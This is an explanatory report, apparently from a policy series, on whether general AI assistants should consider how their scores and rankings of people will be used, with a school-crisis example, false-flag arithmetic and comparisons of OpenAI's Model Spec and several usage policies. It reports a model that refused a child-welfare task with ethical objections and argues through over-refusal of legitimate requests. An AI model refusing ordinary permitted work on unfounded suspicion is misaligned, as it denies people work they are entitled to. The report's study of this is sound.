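# Should general AI assistants consider how their scores and rankings of people will be used?

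## Scoring, ranking and flagging people with a general assistant

A general AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a model built for many tasks, and some people use it to assess other people. An employer can paste in two hundred job applications and ask who deserves an interview. A landlord can ask which applicants will pay the rent on time, a benefits office can ask which claims look fraudulent, and a police analyst can ask which names in a file merit a closer look. The person being assessed is usually absent from the conversation, and somebody else acts on the answer. That action may help or coerce the person, and people disagree about whether the assistant should consider this when it answers.

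### Scores, rankings and flags

Suppose a school district uploads a file listing each pupil's attendance, marks, disciplinary record and visits to the nurse, and asks which pupils are likely to be in crisis in the coming months. The assistant's answer can take three forms.

A score is a number attached to a person, such as an estimated probability of some outcome, which might be 0.14 for one pupil and 0.01 for another. A ranking puts the pupils in order but doesn't show how far apart they are. A flag is a yes-or-no mark that singles a pupil out for attention or action. To turn scores into flags, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which a pupil is flagged.

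Of the three outputs, a score gives the reader the most information and leaves the most for them to decide. A counsellor who sees 0.03 can judge that a 3% risk is too low to act on. A ranking hides the level of risk, so the pupil ranked first in a calm school may be in less danger than the pupil ranked fiftieth in a troubled one. It also leaves the cutoff to the reader, who may have thirty counselling places and simply stop at the thirtieth name. A flag already includes a cutoff. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to miss a pupil at risk compared with troubling one who was fine. If the district asks for flags without giving a threshold, the assistant makes that choice for it, whether or not anyone notices.

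In 2012 Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System, which estimates each middle-school pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The system calculates a continuous score and uses thresholds to convert it into risk categories, as Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) explain in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*. Schools receive a twice-yearly list with green, yellow or red beside each name, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). Two pupils with almost the same score get different colours if they are on opposite sides of a threshold, and a counsellor who has only the list cannot tell that their scores were close.

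A model can also rank people fairly well but score them badly. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 316 prediction tasks without giving them any solved examples. It measured ranking by the AUC, the chance that a model places a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not (0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect). GPT-4o-mini's median AUC was a respectable 0.72, but there was typically a gap of about 24 percentage points between the probabilities it gave and what happened. The scores for a task were often too high overall or too low overall, even though their order was fairly accurate.

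Those models are old now. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reports estimates from newer ones that were off by only 1.6 to 4.1 points, but those estimates were of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tests, and it is hard to know how much of that accuracy carries over to predictions about teenagers. Replacing the number with a phrase like "high risk" doesn't help much either. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that language models asked to put probabilities into words generally chose their words consistently but matched them poorly to the numbers.

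### The parties, and what happens to the person scored

The developer trains the model and sets its general rules. The deployer is the person, firm or agency that uses the assistant and receives the scores, in this case the school district. The European Union's AI Act defines nearly the same two roles but calls the developer the "provider", as the European Commission's *Article 3* page shows. Its definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, so it doesn't cover a parent who asks an assistant to assess a babysitter.

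The person being scored normally has no part in this. The pupil did not write the prompt, may never learn of it, and cannot explain that the absences were for a broken leg. There may soon be exceptions. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026), a commentary, predicts that people will ask their own assistants for character references to show to employers and landlords. It argues that even this choice would not stay free for long, because once the people with the best references share them, not sharing one starts to look suspicious.

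The downstream use of a score is whatever anyone does with it after the assistant produces it. A supportive use offers the scored person something they may decline. A coercive use imposes something on them against their will, such as detention, surveillance, dismissal or loss of benefits. The distinction does not depend on motive, so a compulsory psychiatric examination is coercive even if everyone who arranged it meant well.

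Schools already use software that produces flags of this sort, with mixed results. These are dedicated monitoring products, not general assistants, but they give officials much the same list. The tools scan school accounts and devices for signs of self-harm and notify staff, and the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Monitoring Software for Suicide Risk in Schools* counts early detection and targeted help among their benefits. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts from one such product, Gaggle, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations over four years, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) describes a flag that brought armed police to a girl's home in the middle of the night. The school's counsellor, who was presumably trying to help, told the family she had felt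 she had no choice but to call the police.

Police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old over a joke in a school chat after Gaggle's software flagged it. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said the school had not used the system properly and should have treated the joke as a teachable moment, WUSF reports.

### How a general assistant differs from a purpose-built instrument

The Wisconsin system was built for one kind of assessment. It predicts a single outcome, on-time graduation, from more than 40 facts about each pupil and the school. The state publishes a guide to reading the results, which recommends but does not require that schools turn first to the high-risk group. Because schools record graduation anyway, outsiders could check the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues found that nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, against 70% of high-risk pupils. The categories therefore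 do distinguish between pupils, though most of those with the worst label still graduated on time. The researchers could not rule out that the system had made no difference to graduation.

Scoring people does not require advanced technology. According to *Man and machine* (2026), most risk instruments now used in criminal justice appear to be old-fashioned statistical formulas, for which a researcher specifies the form of the equation from theory or earlier work. A general assistant is far more capable than such a formula, but it lacks all the work people did to prepare the formula before anyone used it.

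Validation requires evidence that a score can support the use someone wants to make of it. The American Educational Research Association and two partner bodies publish the main American guidance on testing, the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014). Under its chapter on *Validity*, testers validate an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, never the test itself. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not justify using it to judge their teachers. Anyone who wants a new use has to supply evidence for it, including a district that uploads a file and asks an assistant for flags. The district usually doesn't have that evidence.

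The district also cannot infer much from the assistant's performance on related tasks. When Ren and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini predict different columns of the same dataset, 81% of the variation in ranking quality lay within datasets and 19% between them. Some of the variation within datasets arises because some columns are harder to predict by any method. Even so, if the assistant predicts absences well, that is weak evidence that it can predict crises.

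The district's request also doesn't define "in crisis", which could mean a suicide attempt, a referral to a psychiatrist or a bad week. Even a well-defined outcome can be the wrong thing to predict. A district deciding whom to help needs to know how likely a pupil is to be in crisis if nobody steps in, but its records show what happened when some pupils did get help. A pupil who was in serious trouble last year, saw a counsellor and recovered will look like a low-risk case, and a model that learns from such records will give a low risk score to the next pupil like that one.

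Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether assistants catch this problem. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a task description, a data dictionary and ten rows of data, and asked for code to predict risk. One correct solution is to train only on people who received no intervention. Without further hints, the five newest models used an acceptable method in 23% of responses about child welfare, 2% about health care and 78% about job training. The six older models did so in 0%, 0% and 20%. When prompts also explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, the newest models used an acceptable method in 1,345 of 1,350 responses.

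The experiment involved writing a prediction model rather than marking names in a file, and the data were synthetic or from published studies. Still, a lack of skill doesn't easily explain the jump, because the models could do the job once they were told what decision the score was for. This suggests that an assistant may need to know something about how a score will be used just to get it right. Users may not correct the assistant's choices, either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which expert analysts went along with their AI agents' randomly assigned preferences on design choices of this kind 86% of the time.

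Finally, a purpose-built instrument normally comes with documents that state its use. The AI Act relies on these documents, defining a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Under the Act's definition, a general-purpose system can serve a variety of purposes. Often no contract between developer and deployer mentions pupils, and the assistant has only a prompt and a file from which to infer how its output will be used.

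### The school case in numbers

Suppose the district has 10,000 pupils, of whom 200 will be in crisis. The base rate, the proportion of a group to whom the predicted outcome happens, is then 2%. If the assistant flags 80% of those 200 pupils and 10% of the other 9,800, it flags 160 pupils who will be in crisis and 980 who will not. Those 980 are false flags, meaning flags on people to whom the outcome would not have happened.

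| | Will be in crisis | Will not be in crisis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 980 | 1,140 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 8,820 | 8,860 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,140 flagged pupils, 160 will be in crisis, or about 14%, so about six out of seven flags are false. The list is still useful, because a flagged pupil is seven times as likely to be in crisis as the average pupil, and about thirty times as likely as one without a flag. But 40 pupils in crisis are not on it.

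These figures are invented, but they don't understate the technology's accuracy. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed algorithms that caught between 45% and 82% of cases and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of everyone else. In the populations studied, between 6% and 17% of flags were correct. They thought this too inaccurate even for deciding whom to prioritise for treatment, so using such a list to offer support is also disputed. WUSF reports that the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, judged nearly two-thirds of 1,200 alerts to be nonissues. Those alerts flagged pieces of writing and images rather than whole pupils, and one batch included more than 200 homework assignments.

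Only a much better model would fix this. In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) works through the arithmetic for tools that predict violence by defendants awaiting trial, and it applies to any flag. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which a flag catches real cases divided by the rate at which it marks everyone else. Here it is 80% over 10%, or 8. Before any flag, the odds that a pupil will be in crisis are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The flag multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8 to 49, which is a probability of 8 in 57, or 14%. For a quarter of flags to be right, the ratio would have to be about 16, which means halving the false flags without missing any more pupils. For half to be right, it would have to be 49, with false flags on just 1.6% of the pupils who are fine. Pollanen puts the ratio for current pretrial tools at between 2 and 6.

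Most of a tool's flags can be wrong when the outcome is rare, even if its AUC is good, because AUC does not change with the base rate. Pollanen estimates that with an AUC of 0.70, about 70% of a tool's flags are correct when half the group will have the outcome, but about 10% are correct when 3% will.

The district has not yet decided what to do with the 1,140 names. The names, the flags and the 14% would be the same whichever use it chose. It could have a counsellor offer each pupil a conversation, which any pupil could decline. The counsellor would make 980 offers to pupils who did not need one, which would take staff time and cause some embarrassment. The district could instead pass the list to the police, who would make about seven visits for every pupil in crisis they reached, and nobody could decline a visit.

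### The question

When the request arrives, the assistant cannot tell which of these will happen. The district may mention its wellbeing team or say nothing, and it may not have decided yet. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) points out that a model's inability to understand how its outputs will be used is not a new problem, and that the same difficulty has complicated the governance of research with both harmless and harmful applications.

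Should the possibility of a police visit change what the assistant does with the district's file, and if so, how? The assistant might ask who will receive the list, give scores where the district wanted flags, state prominently that six flags in seven will be false, or decline. Current models respond differently from one another. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, 44 responses from the older group of models raised ethical concerns and refused the child-welfare task, and 43 of those came from a single model.

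There are three main positions. The first is that the assistant should score people as asked and leave the use of the scores to the deployer, who knows the circumstances and makes the decision. The second is that it should refuse requests for uses on fixed lists of prohibited uses and help with the rest. The third is that it should judge the likely use from the request and its context, and answer accordingly.

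## The case for scoring as asked and leaving the use to the deployer

On this view the assistant should do the district's task as well as it can, and the district should decide between counsellors and police. The assistant still has to be honest about its work, so it should warn that about six in seven of the 1,140 names on the list are false flags. It can also ask what a score is for if it needs to know that to get the score right, but it shouldn't make its help depend on whether it approves of the use.

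The Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, is the fullest public statement of something like this view. OpenAI holds a qualified version of the view, and the latest revision of the document moves somewhat away from it. But OpenAI has published its reasons, which make a good starting point.

### What the assistant can see

The district's analyst knows whether the schools have counsellors, who asked for the list and what happened to last year's. But OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere.

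The assistant often has even less information, because many deployers reach it through an API, a connection over which their own software sends requests and receives the output. OpenAI (2025) acknowledges in the October 2025 version of the Model Spec that an assistant used this way cannot know whether there is a separate end user, or what that person does with its output. A school district's software could send one pupil's record at a time and ask for a number between 0 and 1, with nothing in the request to show whether the score was for a counselling programme or a policing one.

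An assistant that tries to guess how a list will be used has the same base-rate problem as the district's list. Suppose 1,000 districts upload similar files, and 50 of them will pass the names to the police. If the assistant suspects 60% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950, it suspects 30 districts correctly and 95 wrongly. If it refuses all 125, about three in four refusals are over-refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests. Pupils in 95 districts may miss a counsellor's visit, and 20 districts still get a list for the police. A district that knows how the assistant works can also leave out the word "police".

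These numbers are invented, and they are a stronger argument against refusing than against asking, since a district can easily answer a question about who will receive the list. Counting mistakes also leaves out how serious each one is. A district can look for another tool after a refusal, but a pupil can't undo a police visit. Still, an assistant with this little information has good reason to distrust its suspicions.

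### What the deployer knows, and whom it answers to

The district also sees what happens after it uses the flags, which the assistant will probably never find out. If the flags send counsellors to the wrong pupils in October, the district can change the threshold in November.

The law places duties on the people who act on a score. A district that suspends a pupil has to follow rules on discipline, and an employer who rejects an applicant can face a discrimination claim. A benefits office that stops someone's payments will often have to give reasons and hear an appeal. An assistant hasn't heard from the scored person, whether it scores them or refuses on their behalf, but these procedures let that person take part and produce evidence such as a doctor's letter about a broken leg.

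OpenAI also relies on competition. It gives businesses that build on its models broad latitude, trusting that those which impose overly restrictive rules on their users will do worse in an open market. That is plausible for chatbot users, who can go elsewhere, but competition does very little for people being scored. A prospective tenant is not a customer of the landlord's screening tool, and the landlord may be happy with a harsh one. So for scores, the case for trusting the deployer has to rest mainly on law, and to a lesser extent on professional standards and bad publicity.

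### Predictable tools

Suppose two school districts upload identical files, and one mentions its school police officer in passing. If the assistant refuses only that district, the district will learn to leave context out of its prompts, and the assistant will have less information next time. Staff also can't build a service around a tool that may stop working mid-year because someone phrased a request differently.

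An assistant is harder to audit if it considers how its scores will be used. To check whether it scores Black and white pupils alike, an auditor might send it pairs of records that differ only in race and compare the scores. If the assistant also reacts to hints about their use, the auditor has to vary those hints too, and can't compare a pair if the assistant refuses to score either record.

OpenAI makes a related argument for written rules in general. It says that specific guidance replaces many separate judgement calls, so similar prompts get similar answers, and people can point to a text when a model surprises them. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, the public would have no way to debate where it should refuse. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes test scenarios that OpenAI released to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec.

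OpenAI thinks more intelligent models would still need such rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-offs to make when values conflict. Predictability is a reason to prefer rules to case-by-case judgement, but it doesn't particularly support a rule of compliance, since "Never rank pupils for the police" is about as predictable as "score every file". OpenAI also doubts that rules can cover everything. As systems become more autonomous, it expects trust to depend increasingly on dispositions such as reasoning well about human values in context.

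### The developer's lack of a mandate

If a popular model refuses to compile a list for the police, every district that uses it gets the same refusal, decided by a company their residents didn't elect, whereas a counsellor who refuses is one employee acting on conscience. OpenAI gives this as a reason for its approach. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It treats benefiting humanity as the company's goal and doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own initiative.

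The same idea appears in the view of AI as "normal technology", a phrase popularized by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. On this view, people and institutions should decide what to do with AI, even if it is very powerful. Andrew Hall sets out the best case for and against this view in *The Dictatorship Eval*, an evaluation of how readily AI models help with authoritarian requests.

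Hall illustrates the "normal technology" side with an official who asks for help to "optimize citizen engagement scoring". The request could serve legitimate public administration or repression, depending on context the model doesn't have. A model that refused everything open to misuse would be useless for most legitimate institutional work. Democracies also already have elected governments and courts to control officials, and a private company that dictates to them through its product puts itself above them. Pete Hegseth, as head of the Pentagon, made much the same complaint when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions.

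The opposing argument is that powerful models without the right values will become tools for bad actors, so developers should look for authoritarian tendencies and train them out. Hall thinks both sides are partly right. He proposes giving models the ability to recognize what they are helping to build, and letting democratic, regulatory and contractual arrangements determine when they should act on it. In the school case, the assistant might notice that the list is going to the police, and a state law or the district's contract would determine whether the assistant stops. The public would keep its authority, but the assistant would no longer ignore how the list is used.

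Kapoor and Narayanan developed their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. If they are right, a school's rules about who may see a crisis list could matter more than anything the model does with the request. They also want institutions to reform.

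The strength of the mandate argument depends on who the deployer is. An elected school board has a better claim to deference than a landlord, who has no more public mandate than the developer, and a far better claim than a government that has abolished elections. Training a model to comply is also a choice the developer makes for millions of people. Supporters of compliance can reply that it at least leaves the decision with someone whom voters or courts can hold accountable, which is a good answer where such accountability exists in practice.

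### How the Model Spec ranks instructions

OpenAI mainly relies on a "chain of command", which assigns every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI calls its API customers "developers", and most of them are what this report calls deployers. The table shows the levels in the October 2025 version.

| Level | Source of the instructions | Who can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec and OpenAI's detailed policies | Nobody |
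| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in system messages | OpenAI |
| Developer | The deployer, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI; the deployer can replace the defaults |
| User | The person in the conversation, plus some defaults in the Spec | OpenAI and the deployer; the user can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults in the Spec | Any of these parties, even by implication |

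Suppose the district instructs its own tool to give each record a crisis score, and a staff member then uploads the file. Under OpenAI's procedure, the assistant collects every instruction that might apply. It drops any that conflict with higher-level instructions, any that a later message at the same level replaces, and any that look like mistakes. It follows the rest, considering their evident intent as well as their wording, and the procedure includes no step for judging whether the district deserves help.

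By default, an assistant isn't bound by instructions in uploaded files or quoted text. If a pupil file contains a note that the records are for pastoral care only, the assistant should treat the note as information, not as an order. The note could still affect how the assistant reads the request.

When a request is ambiguous, the assistant should assume good intentions and refuse only when the chain of command requires it. OpenAI illustrates this with a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. It approves an answer that mentions the industry's heavy regulation and proceeds with the plan, and marks as a violation one that starts with ethical questions for the user to consider.

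OpenAI connects this example with intellectual freedom, which its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes as letting people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. That justification fits scoring less well, because freedom to discuss ideas doesn't obviously include a freedom to have other people rated. A crisis score is about a named child who has no say in it, whereas a tobacco plan is about nobody in particular, and its future customers will choose whether to buy.

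OpenAI's shoplifting example is a closer comparison. In it, the assistant should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to watch for, even though a thief could pose as a shopkeeper. OpenAI accepts this risk and classes that case as human misuse rather than AI misbehaviour. It deals with misuse through its usage policies and can act against the user's account.

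The Spec also bars models from acting as enforcers of law or morality, for example by whistleblowing. OpenAI instead does its own automated monitoring and, after human review, may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. It has thus moved many of its checks on misuse out of the model's replies. This works less well for scores, because people usually misuse a list in an office after the conversation has ended, where OpenAI's monitoring can't detect it.

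### Red lines and root rules

Some limits apply whatever the deployer wants. OpenAI commits to never letting its models facilitate severe harms such as persecution and mass surveillance, and it rules out using them for "targeted or scaled exclusion". Its root-level rules are also mostly prohibitions, and it tries to keep them few because it expects AI to become basic infrastructure for a very wide range of people.

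Ranking citizens by disloyalty for a secret police force crosses these red lines. Ordinary scoring is harder to classify because the passage doesn't define "mass surveillance" or "scaled exclusion". Most readers would probably not call it mass surveillance to score all 10,000 pupils every term, or scaled exclusion to rank 500 job applicants and reject 480. But a school district that also scored every private message would be getting close to mass surveillance.

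The red lines also pose a difficulty for the position, because OpenAI cannot enforce them without considering use in at least the extreme cases. A party organiser sending invitations to a rally and a police force planning arrests may both want the same list of the people most likely to attend. Recognising the police request as persecution takes some knowledge of how the list will be used.

The more ordinary rules leave a lot of scoring unrestricted. The privacy rule bars the assistant from supplying private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. It can give out the phone number of a mayor's office but not the mayor's personal number. The rule would apply to a landlord who asks the assistant to find an applicant's medical history, but probably not to one who pastes in an application form, because OpenAI makes an exception for some transformations of sensitive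 material that the user supplies. A crisis score fits neither case very well, because it is a sensitive claim about a pupil that was not in the file before.

OpenAI also prohibits the assistant from giving detailed, actionable steps for illicit activities or for harming people, and requires it to operate within applicable law. These rules should stop it from helping an employer who openly asks for a ranking that breaks discrimination law. They don't cover lawful coercion, and many of the uses that worry people are lawful, including the compulsory psychiatric examination of a pupil.

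OpenAI links fairness to openness. People need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so that they can question it. With a crisis score, the district would have to provide that openness, since the assistant has no contact with the pupil.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), compares it with the previous version and finds the red lines unchanged and the chain of command fundamentally the same. The stated purpose of root rules now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information and lawbreaking, and less on preventing physical harm. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are still defaults that users and deployers can change.

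In other respects OpenAI now asks its models for more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and acting with care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. The pupils on a crisis list are among those people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the change because models are taking more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address.

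KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report on new guidance about context, explains that a model should state its assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when a mistake would be serious. A file on pupils' mental health is sensitive, so this guidance matters when a model scores pupils from one. But preferences that the model infers from context must never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level.

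The revision also includes a principle of "contextual integrity", under which information that suits a private answer may not belong in an email or a shared document. In OpenAI's example, a user once mentioned her pregnancy, and the model must not reveal it in a draft to her colleagues. That example protects the user's own information, but if OpenAI applied the same principle to third parties, moving pupils' nurse records into a police file would be hard to justify.

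OpenAI still doesn't let the model decide. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns that a model which privately works out what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose, substitutes its own judgment and risks paternalism. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked, but the choice remains the user's. In the school case, the assistant could point out that most police visits would go to pupils who were fine, then produce the list if the district still wanted it and no firm rule prohibited it. This seems the most defensible version of the position, because the assistant gives the use some consideration but leaves the decision to the district. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the document.

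### Who protects the scored person

These arguments all depend on someone later in the process protecting the person being scored, and sometimes nobody does. Gaggle's chief executive may well have been right to blame the school in the Tennessee case, but by then the police had already arrested the child.

The law can help people only if they find out they were scored. A job applicant rejected by form letter has no reason to suspect that an assistant ranked the applications. Even an applicant who knows may find that no rule forbids what the employer did, or may win an appeal long after someone else has taken the job. If the state is the deployer, it may also have written the law that permits the use.

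Defenders of the position can reply that legislators should fix weak laws, and that they might feel less pressure to do so if assistants quietly screened out the worst requests. This is a fair point about the long run and fits with Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's call for institutional reform, but it doesn't help a pupil whose district uploads the file before the reform happens.

A developer could try to fill the gap by contract, requiring every deployer that scores people to notify them and offer an appeal to a human, and closing the accounts of deployers that don't comply. The model would still not have to judge anyone's purposes. But the developer would then be setting rules for how school districts and employers treat people, which is much of what the mandate argument was meant to prevent.

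## The case for fixed lists of prohibited uses

Another view is that developers and legislators should decide which uses are off limits before any district uploads a file, publish the list and apply it to everyone. If the list rules out ranking pupils for the police, the assistant declines that request from every district. Otherwise, it does the work. Neither the district nor the assistant has to decide mid-task whether ranking a particular group of pupils is a good idea.

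Lists of prohibited uses already exist. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each publish a usage policy that their customers must follow, and the European Union's AI Act bans a few uses and sets requirements for many more.

### What a published list offers

A school district can read a list of prohibited uses before it buys an assistant. If the list rules out its plan, the district can change the plan or find another supplier, which is much better than having the assistant refuse halfway through the school year. Parents can read the list too. A parent who learns that the school sent a crisis list to the police can cite the prohibited uses when complaining to the school board or the developer.

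A fixed list should also produce similar responses to similar requests. In Zhang and Coston's experiment, one model produced nearly all the refusals of the child-welfare task, and a family's chance of being scored shouldn't depend on which model an agency licenses. A developer's list fixes this only for that developer's customers, so applying the same rule across the market requires legislation.

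Putting bans in legislation also addresses the complaint that nobody elected the developer. Legislators debate a ban in public, courts interpret it, and voters can replace the people who wrote it. A company can rewrite its usage policy whenever it likes, but outsiders can at least compare the versions and object to a change, which they can't do with a judgement a model makes privately.

A rule can also bind the district after the conversation ends. In October, the assistant sees only a prompt and a file, so it would have to guess what the district will do with the results. If the district forwards the names to the police in November, a regulator can read the emails and punish the breach.

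Any list written in advance will block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones that its drafters didn't think of. Supporters accept these errors because a fixed list makes clear which uses are prohibited. How serious the errors are depends on what the list contains.

### What the developers prohibit

Anthropic's revised *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the text. OpenAI's revised *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google revised its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* on 17 December 2024, according to Swipe Insight's *Google Updates Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy with Clearer Guidelines* (2024), and said in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that the revision added no new rules.

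| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social scoring | Bars scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour "without notification or their consent" | Bars classifying people by social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data | General rules on rights and tracking |
| Predictive policing | Bars it, and bars suggesting whom to investigate, arrest or detain | Bars predicting crime solely from traits or profiling; police uses need approval | General rules on rights and tracking |
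| Profiling | Bars compiling profiles to disclose without people's agreement, if this furthers another banned use | Bars profiling private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bars using personal data without legally required consent |
| Surveillance | Bars tracking people's movements, communications or associations without consent | Bars monitoring private or sensitive information without authorisation | Bars tracking or monitoring people without consent |
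| Decisions about people | Requires qualified human review and disclosure in listed areas | Requires human review of high-stakes actions | Requires human supervision of harmful automated decisions in high-risk areas |

The companies differ most on social scoring. Anthropic's rule prohibits a landlord from secretly rating applicants' trustworthiness, but may allow it if the application form mentions the rating. The wording leaves it unclear whether applicants must also agree. OpenAI's rule has no exception for disclosure or consent, and is so broad that, read literally, it would stop a teacher from asking for help sorting pupils into working groups by how well they get along. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend that, since the same policy allows high-stakes uses in education and employment as long as a human reviews them. But a deployer won't find a clear answer on whether it may rank job applicants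 by conscientiousness.

Anthropic has the stricter rule on policing. It bars suggesting that someone be investigated, whatever the evidence, and it counts analyzing previously collected data as tracking. OpenAI bans crime prediction only when the prediction rests *solely* on traits or profiling, so adding a previous arrest to the file might be enough to avoid the ban. OpenAI now requires its own review and approval for any law enforcement purpose. An earlier version of its *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence work but didn't mention the police.

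Lists also loosen over time. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned social scoring, with no exception for notice or consent, and barred businesses from using Claude to make any automated decisions about jobs or housing. It also barred all law enforcement use, except that American agencies could use Claude for back-office work and a few other tasks, such as finding missing people. Employers and landlords may now use Claude to screen and rank applicants if they meet certain conditions. The change may well be sensible, because a flat ban also stops a careful employer from using a tool that could be fairer than a tired manager, but the applicants had no say in it.

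Both companies also make exceptions for governments. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to an agency's mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate, and OpenAI may approve partners case by case. For these customers the list isn't fixed, and company staff make the judgments that the list was supposed to replace.

### Who gets human review

A usage policy can protect the person who reads an assistant's answer without protecting the person the answer is about, as Anthropic's did for part of 2025 and 2026.

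Anthropic requires extra safeguards in areas such as law, finance and employment, including review by a qualified human. In 2025 it clarified that these requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, not to business-to-business use, according to Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks*. The safeguards would cover someone who asked a law firm's chatbot about an eviction, because the answer would go to a consumer. If a screening company used Claude to rank tenants and sold the ranking to a landlord, the requirements would not apply, because the ranking would go from one business to another. Anthropic's rules would then require neither a qualified reviewer nor a notice to the tenants, although the tenants would have the most at stake. Anthropic's other prohibitions and the law would still apply.

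The November 2026 revision removes that limit. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses Claude to make what Anthropic calls a high-risk recommendation, such as ranking job candidates or rental applications, or deciding eligibility for public benefits. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must meaningfully review it before anyone acts on it. The deployer must also tell the subject of the decision that AI helped produce it. This partly addresses the problem that people can't challenge a score they never hear about.

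One weakness is that the requirements don't cover internal analysis that is "not the ultimate High-risk AI Recommendation delivered", and a deployer could be tempted to put a great deal in that category. An employer would struggle to do so, since the list names candidate ranking. Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Anthropic's safeguards team can warn a customer or cut off its access, but it can't easily see whether a manager read the applications or just accepted the top ten names. The policy also gives a rejected applicant no procedure for demanding the review.

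In one place the revision takes account of whether a use helps or harms the person. Where the law permits, a deployer can skip human review when a decision is wholly favourable to the individual and falls into one of a few categories, such as granting a public benefit or a place in a healthcare programme. An agency could therefore let Claude approve claims in full by itself, but a person would need to check every partial approval or rejection. This rule roughly matches the distinction between supportive and coercive uses.

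### OpenAI's rules for police and security agencies

When a police force gets approval to use OpenAI's models, a separate document applies, *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. It prohibits any system that makes or triggers a decision without human input when an individual's rights, liberty or safety are directly at stake. For example, it prohibits automated findings that someone meets the legal standard for surveillance, arrest or detention.

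The rule permits a lot of scoring. A model is not allowed to determine that there are legal grounds to arrest a man, but it can apparently rank him first among 300 suspects and leave the decision to arrest him to a detective. If the detective always arrests whoever is ranked first, the ranking has the same effect as the prohibited finding.

OpenAI anticipates this by requiring human judgment to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal". It notes that reviewers may defer to the system, lack the time to assess its output, or be unable to understand it. Suppose a police sergeant approves all 1,140 names on the school district's list in one four-hour sitting. That is less than 13 seconds per pupil, too little time to find out that a boy missed school because he broke his leg. The sergeant would have made every decision without exercising meaningful judgment. OpenAI says it will consider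 whether a system allows for real judgment and will help agencies design tools that make it practical to intervene. But it doesn't set a minimum time per case or say how often reviewers should disagree with the model, so an outsider would find it hard to show that an agency had failed to meet the requirement.

The document also explains what OpenAI means by mass domestic surveillance, which the Model Spec's red lines leave undefined. The term includes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights, and inferring sensitive traits about identifiable people and using those traits to disadvantage them. Inferring the traits doesn't break that last rule by itself, so someone has to check how the agency used them.

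OpenAI argues on democratic grounds for having these limits and for keeping them few. It says that it is neither elected nor an oversight body, and that decisions about force and privacy belong to governments that answer to their publics. It expects its rulings on particular cases to build up into a kind of case law. But courts publish their precedents, while OpenAI promises only to share its rulings within the company and to communicate any resulting changes to the principles. An agency that wants to know what is allowed, or a citizen who suspects that an agency broke the rules, will therefore have less information than case law would provide.

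### The EU AI Act

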